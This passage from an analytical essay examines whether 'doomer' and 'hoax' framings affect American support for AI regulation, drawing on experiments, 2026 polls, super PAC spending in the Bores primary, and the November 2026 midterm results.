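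With fewer than 50 people in each group, and intentions measured instead of behaviour, this is suggestive evidence at best. Still, it suggests that "doomer" might reduce support for a proposal even among voters who accept the forecast. If the word makes a voter picture someone blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, the voter may like the proposal less because of who seems to be behind it. But the fundraiser did better than the protester although both were environmentalists, so the stereotype was tied more to conduct than to the cause. A retired general or a bishop who calls for limits on AI doesn't fit the stereotype, so the label may not change how voters see them.

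Critics on the left make a different charge, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this charge in three experiments on 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five news headlines about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms (such as bias and misinformation), or its benefits. A control group read none.

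The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, that concern rose slightly. In the second, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result fell just short of significance after correction for the many comparisons and did not recur in the third. People thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe regardless of which headlines they had read.

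That is good evidence against the distraction charge when it is made about ordinary readers. It doesn't cover legislators and editors, who have limited time and could give a hearing or a front page to extinction instead of fraud or bias.

Warnings of extinction may also fail to rouse people for reasons unrelated to any label, so advocates may wrongly blame the word "doomer" when an audience is indifferent. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and don't connect the warnings to their own lives. They found that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They wrote in November 2025, ten months before Jacob Coxon's resignation post reached 100 million people.

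### Polls after the "hoax" posts

ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) questioned 2,545 American adults from 9 to 13 October, about four weeks after Trump's "Hoax Buster" posts. The margin of error for the full sample is two points. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) gives the answers by party:

| Share who say that | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
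|---|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 58% | 47% |
| There is a high risk of human extinction from AI | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| There is a high risk of people losing the ability to decide without AI | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| There is a high risk of more economic inequality | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| The federal government does too little to regulate AI | 80% | 66% | 54% |
| They oppose a new data centre in their community | 81% | 76% | 58% |

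The fifth row is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that the hoax charge has changed public opinion. A month after the president said he was the only guardrail AI needed, most Republicans wanted more regulation. Republicans are less worried than Democrats about extinction from AI, but the 16-point gap is about half the gap on inequality.

ABC News reports that 80 percent of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approve of how he is handling AI, compared with 49 percent of other Republicans. But MAGA Republicans tend to approve of most things he does, and people can approve of how he handles AI without believing that anyone invented the danger.

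The poll doesn't show whether more Republicans feared extinction in August, before the posts. It has an earlier result for only one question, which party people "trust to do a better job handling" AI. The parties were roughly level in April, but by October Democrats led by 26 percent to 19, with 49 percent trusting neither. If the posts had persuaded people that Democrats were spreading a hoax, Republicans should have gained on the issue, but they lost ground.

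That change could have little to do with AI. Democrats were gaining generally, and the same pollsters found that their lead in the House vote among registered voters grew from five points in April to eight in October. Only half the sample answered the question about AI, so a seven-point lead has a margin of error of nearly four points, and a comparison between two polls is even less certain.

Other surveys word their questions about regulation differently, so they don't form a trend, but they would probably show a collapse in support. In June, 68 percent of Americans supported a formal review process for advanced models, according to 720 The Voice's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026). On 22 September, eight days after the posts, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation of AI.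 Ten days later, MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reported a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll in which 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, repeated a question from March. Fifty-three percent of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34 percent thought the opposite. These figures had changed little since March, although Coxon's post, the attack on Hugging Face and the president's intervention all happened in between. Most people probably form their opinion of AI in daily life by using it and worrying about work, with little influence from either side of this dispute. The warnings and the rebuttals may instead have cancelled each other out, but that seems less likely.

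The charge of regulatory capture should be more persuasive than the charge of hoax, because Americans already distrust the people it accuses. In the Quinnipiac survey, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This distrust doesn't seem to turn people against the rules those leaders ask for, though Sacks's allies might hope it would. In the same survey, 86 percent supported making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and only 9 percent opposed it. People who think Amodei is out for himself have a reason to want an outsider to check his work.

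### Dislike of AI and fear of superintelligence

Most of these poll questions are about AI in general. People can dislike AI because it threatens their jobs or raises their electricity bills without having any opinion about superintelligence. Pollsters have to ask separately whether the public wants the kind of restraint whose supporters get called "doomers" or "decels".

In late September, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent thought people would keep little or no control over it.

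People can oppose something without wanting a law against it. Quinnipiac asked a question closer to policy, giving adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and another 47 percent chose to slow down. The option to stop resembles the demand in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, though it covers more systems and sets an easier condition for resuming. So a clear majority holds a view that would get them called "decels", and a large minority wants something near the strict end of the range.

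The share of people who say they fear extinction depends heavily on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac found 73 percent very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", while the ABC survey found 33 percent who saw a "high risk" of extinction. People can be somewhat concerned about a potential threat even if they think it improbable, so the ABC question better measures how many Americans hold a view like Hinton's. A third of adults is far too many to be a fringe.

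If 58 percent of voters oppose building superintelligence and only about 33 percent of adults see a high risk of extinction, then roughly 25 percent or more must oppose it without seeing a high risk. This estimate is rough because the two surveys had different samples. Some of these people may think even a modest risk of extinction is too much. Others may fear losing their jobs or their say in how society works, or dislike the AI companies. When Quinnipiac asked adults which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

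Discrediting every prediction of extinction would still leave a large group who want AI slowed for reasons that "doomer" doesn't describe, which limits what the labels can do. Advocates of restraint should also be careful about counting that group as supporters. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on its AP-NORC poll, says that eight in ten Americans want AI kept under human control. Few of them can have had Yudkowsky's treaty on computer chips in mind, and Jensen Huang probably wants AI kept under human control too.

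### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, is the largest network of super PACs concerned with AI. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network wants one national framework for AI in place of separate state laws. Its best-known donors are Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman.

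Its main opponent is Public First, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and is led by two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. This lends the capture charge some support, since the company was paying to elect people likely to pass rules it wanted. OpenAI's president was likewise paying to elect candidates on the other side.

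Both networks campaigned through affiliates whose names don't suggest any connection to AI. Leading the Future used Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, while Public First used Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group thinks this broke federal disclosure rules. Advocates of restraint have been accused of hiding their funding, but most of it was listed in a public database, so the accusation fits their opponents better.

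### The Bores race

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the bill that became the state's frontier AI law. In 2026 he ran for Congress in the 12th district, in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary effectively decides the seat. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million, or 42 percent, supporting or opposing him. He lost the primary in June to Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblyman.

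Alex Bores's defeat is weak evidence that the labels move votes, although he was known for AI regulation and the AI industry's allies spent heavily against him. One of the network's early advertisements attacked him from the left for having worked at Palantir, a company that supplies software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement. It was aimed at Democrats who are angry about deportations and had nothing to do with whether AI might kill everyone. The campaign's planners had enough money to call him a "doomer" or a "decel" on television every night, and they probably would have done so if they had thought it would turn Manhattan Democrats against him.

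One advertisement can't show what a whole campaign avoided, and campaigners in any race use whichever attack hurts most. "Doomer" might work on some voters and still be a weaker attack in that district than one about Palantir. Lasher also had strengths unrelated to AI, including his past work for Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman. Both networks spent on the race, so nobody can say what the result would have been without them.

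Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." This is plausible because reporters covering the race kept writing about who was paying for it, though a losing candidate has an obvious reason to say so.

The money could matter even if it persuaded nobody, because state legislators who hope to run for Congress have now seen what happened to Bores and may hesitate to sponsor an AI bill. The spending is a more concrete penalty for supporting restraint than an insult from David Sacks. It also penalized Bores for what he did, which was to write a law requiring safety plans and incident reports. The network would have had the same reason to oppose him if he had written it out of concern about fraud.

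### The November midterms

Leading the Future became much more cautious after the primaries. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still held $34 million, according to the Intercept article *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which describes AI super PACs changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. Only 5 percent of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. They may have been saving money for 2028, or keeping a reserve to frighten legislators. Still, a group that believed it had a winning argument would probably have made it in more of the close races.

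Democrats were making the opposite argument in many places. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements that attacked technology companies or promised to hold them accountable, and it cites estimates that campaigns spent $60 million on these advertisements. It had found only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to run on this message, so its totals deserve some caution. Its best point is that campaigns test their messages on voters before paying to broadcast them.

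In North Carolina's first district, one advertisement attacked the Republican candidate, Laurie Buckhout, for having the support of an AI super PAC, which attached the stigma to the industry's money. Voters understand "AI super PAC" without explanation, but a candidate can survive being called a friend of doomers if most voters don't know what a doomer is.

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres helped shape important races and that super PACs favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans these super PACs backed lost. Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

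Public First had an interest in saying so, and there is a simpler explanation. Voters were unhappy with Trump, and Republicans in close races were likely to lose whoever paid for their ads. White (2026) makes a more careful criticism in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Super PACs for AI and cryptocurrency spent $250 million between them. Their candidates won all the safe races, but most of the money they spent on competitive races went to losing candidates. White's total covers two industries, so it can't be compared with the AI networks' spending, but the results show why a super PAC's win rate is a poor measure of its influence.

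The industry's allies did badly in the election, but the result was not a vote for restraint on superintelligence. The most common theme in Tech Oversight's collection linked Big Tech and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Some candidates warned about AI's dangers, and some called for a pause on building data centres. In the ABC survey, 66 percent opposed new data centres anywhere in the country and 72 percent opposed one in their own community, so most opponents object to data centres even outside their own community. But someone who votes against a data centre because of their electricity bill may lose interest once the company agrees to pay for its own power station, even though the companies would still be trying to build superintelligence.
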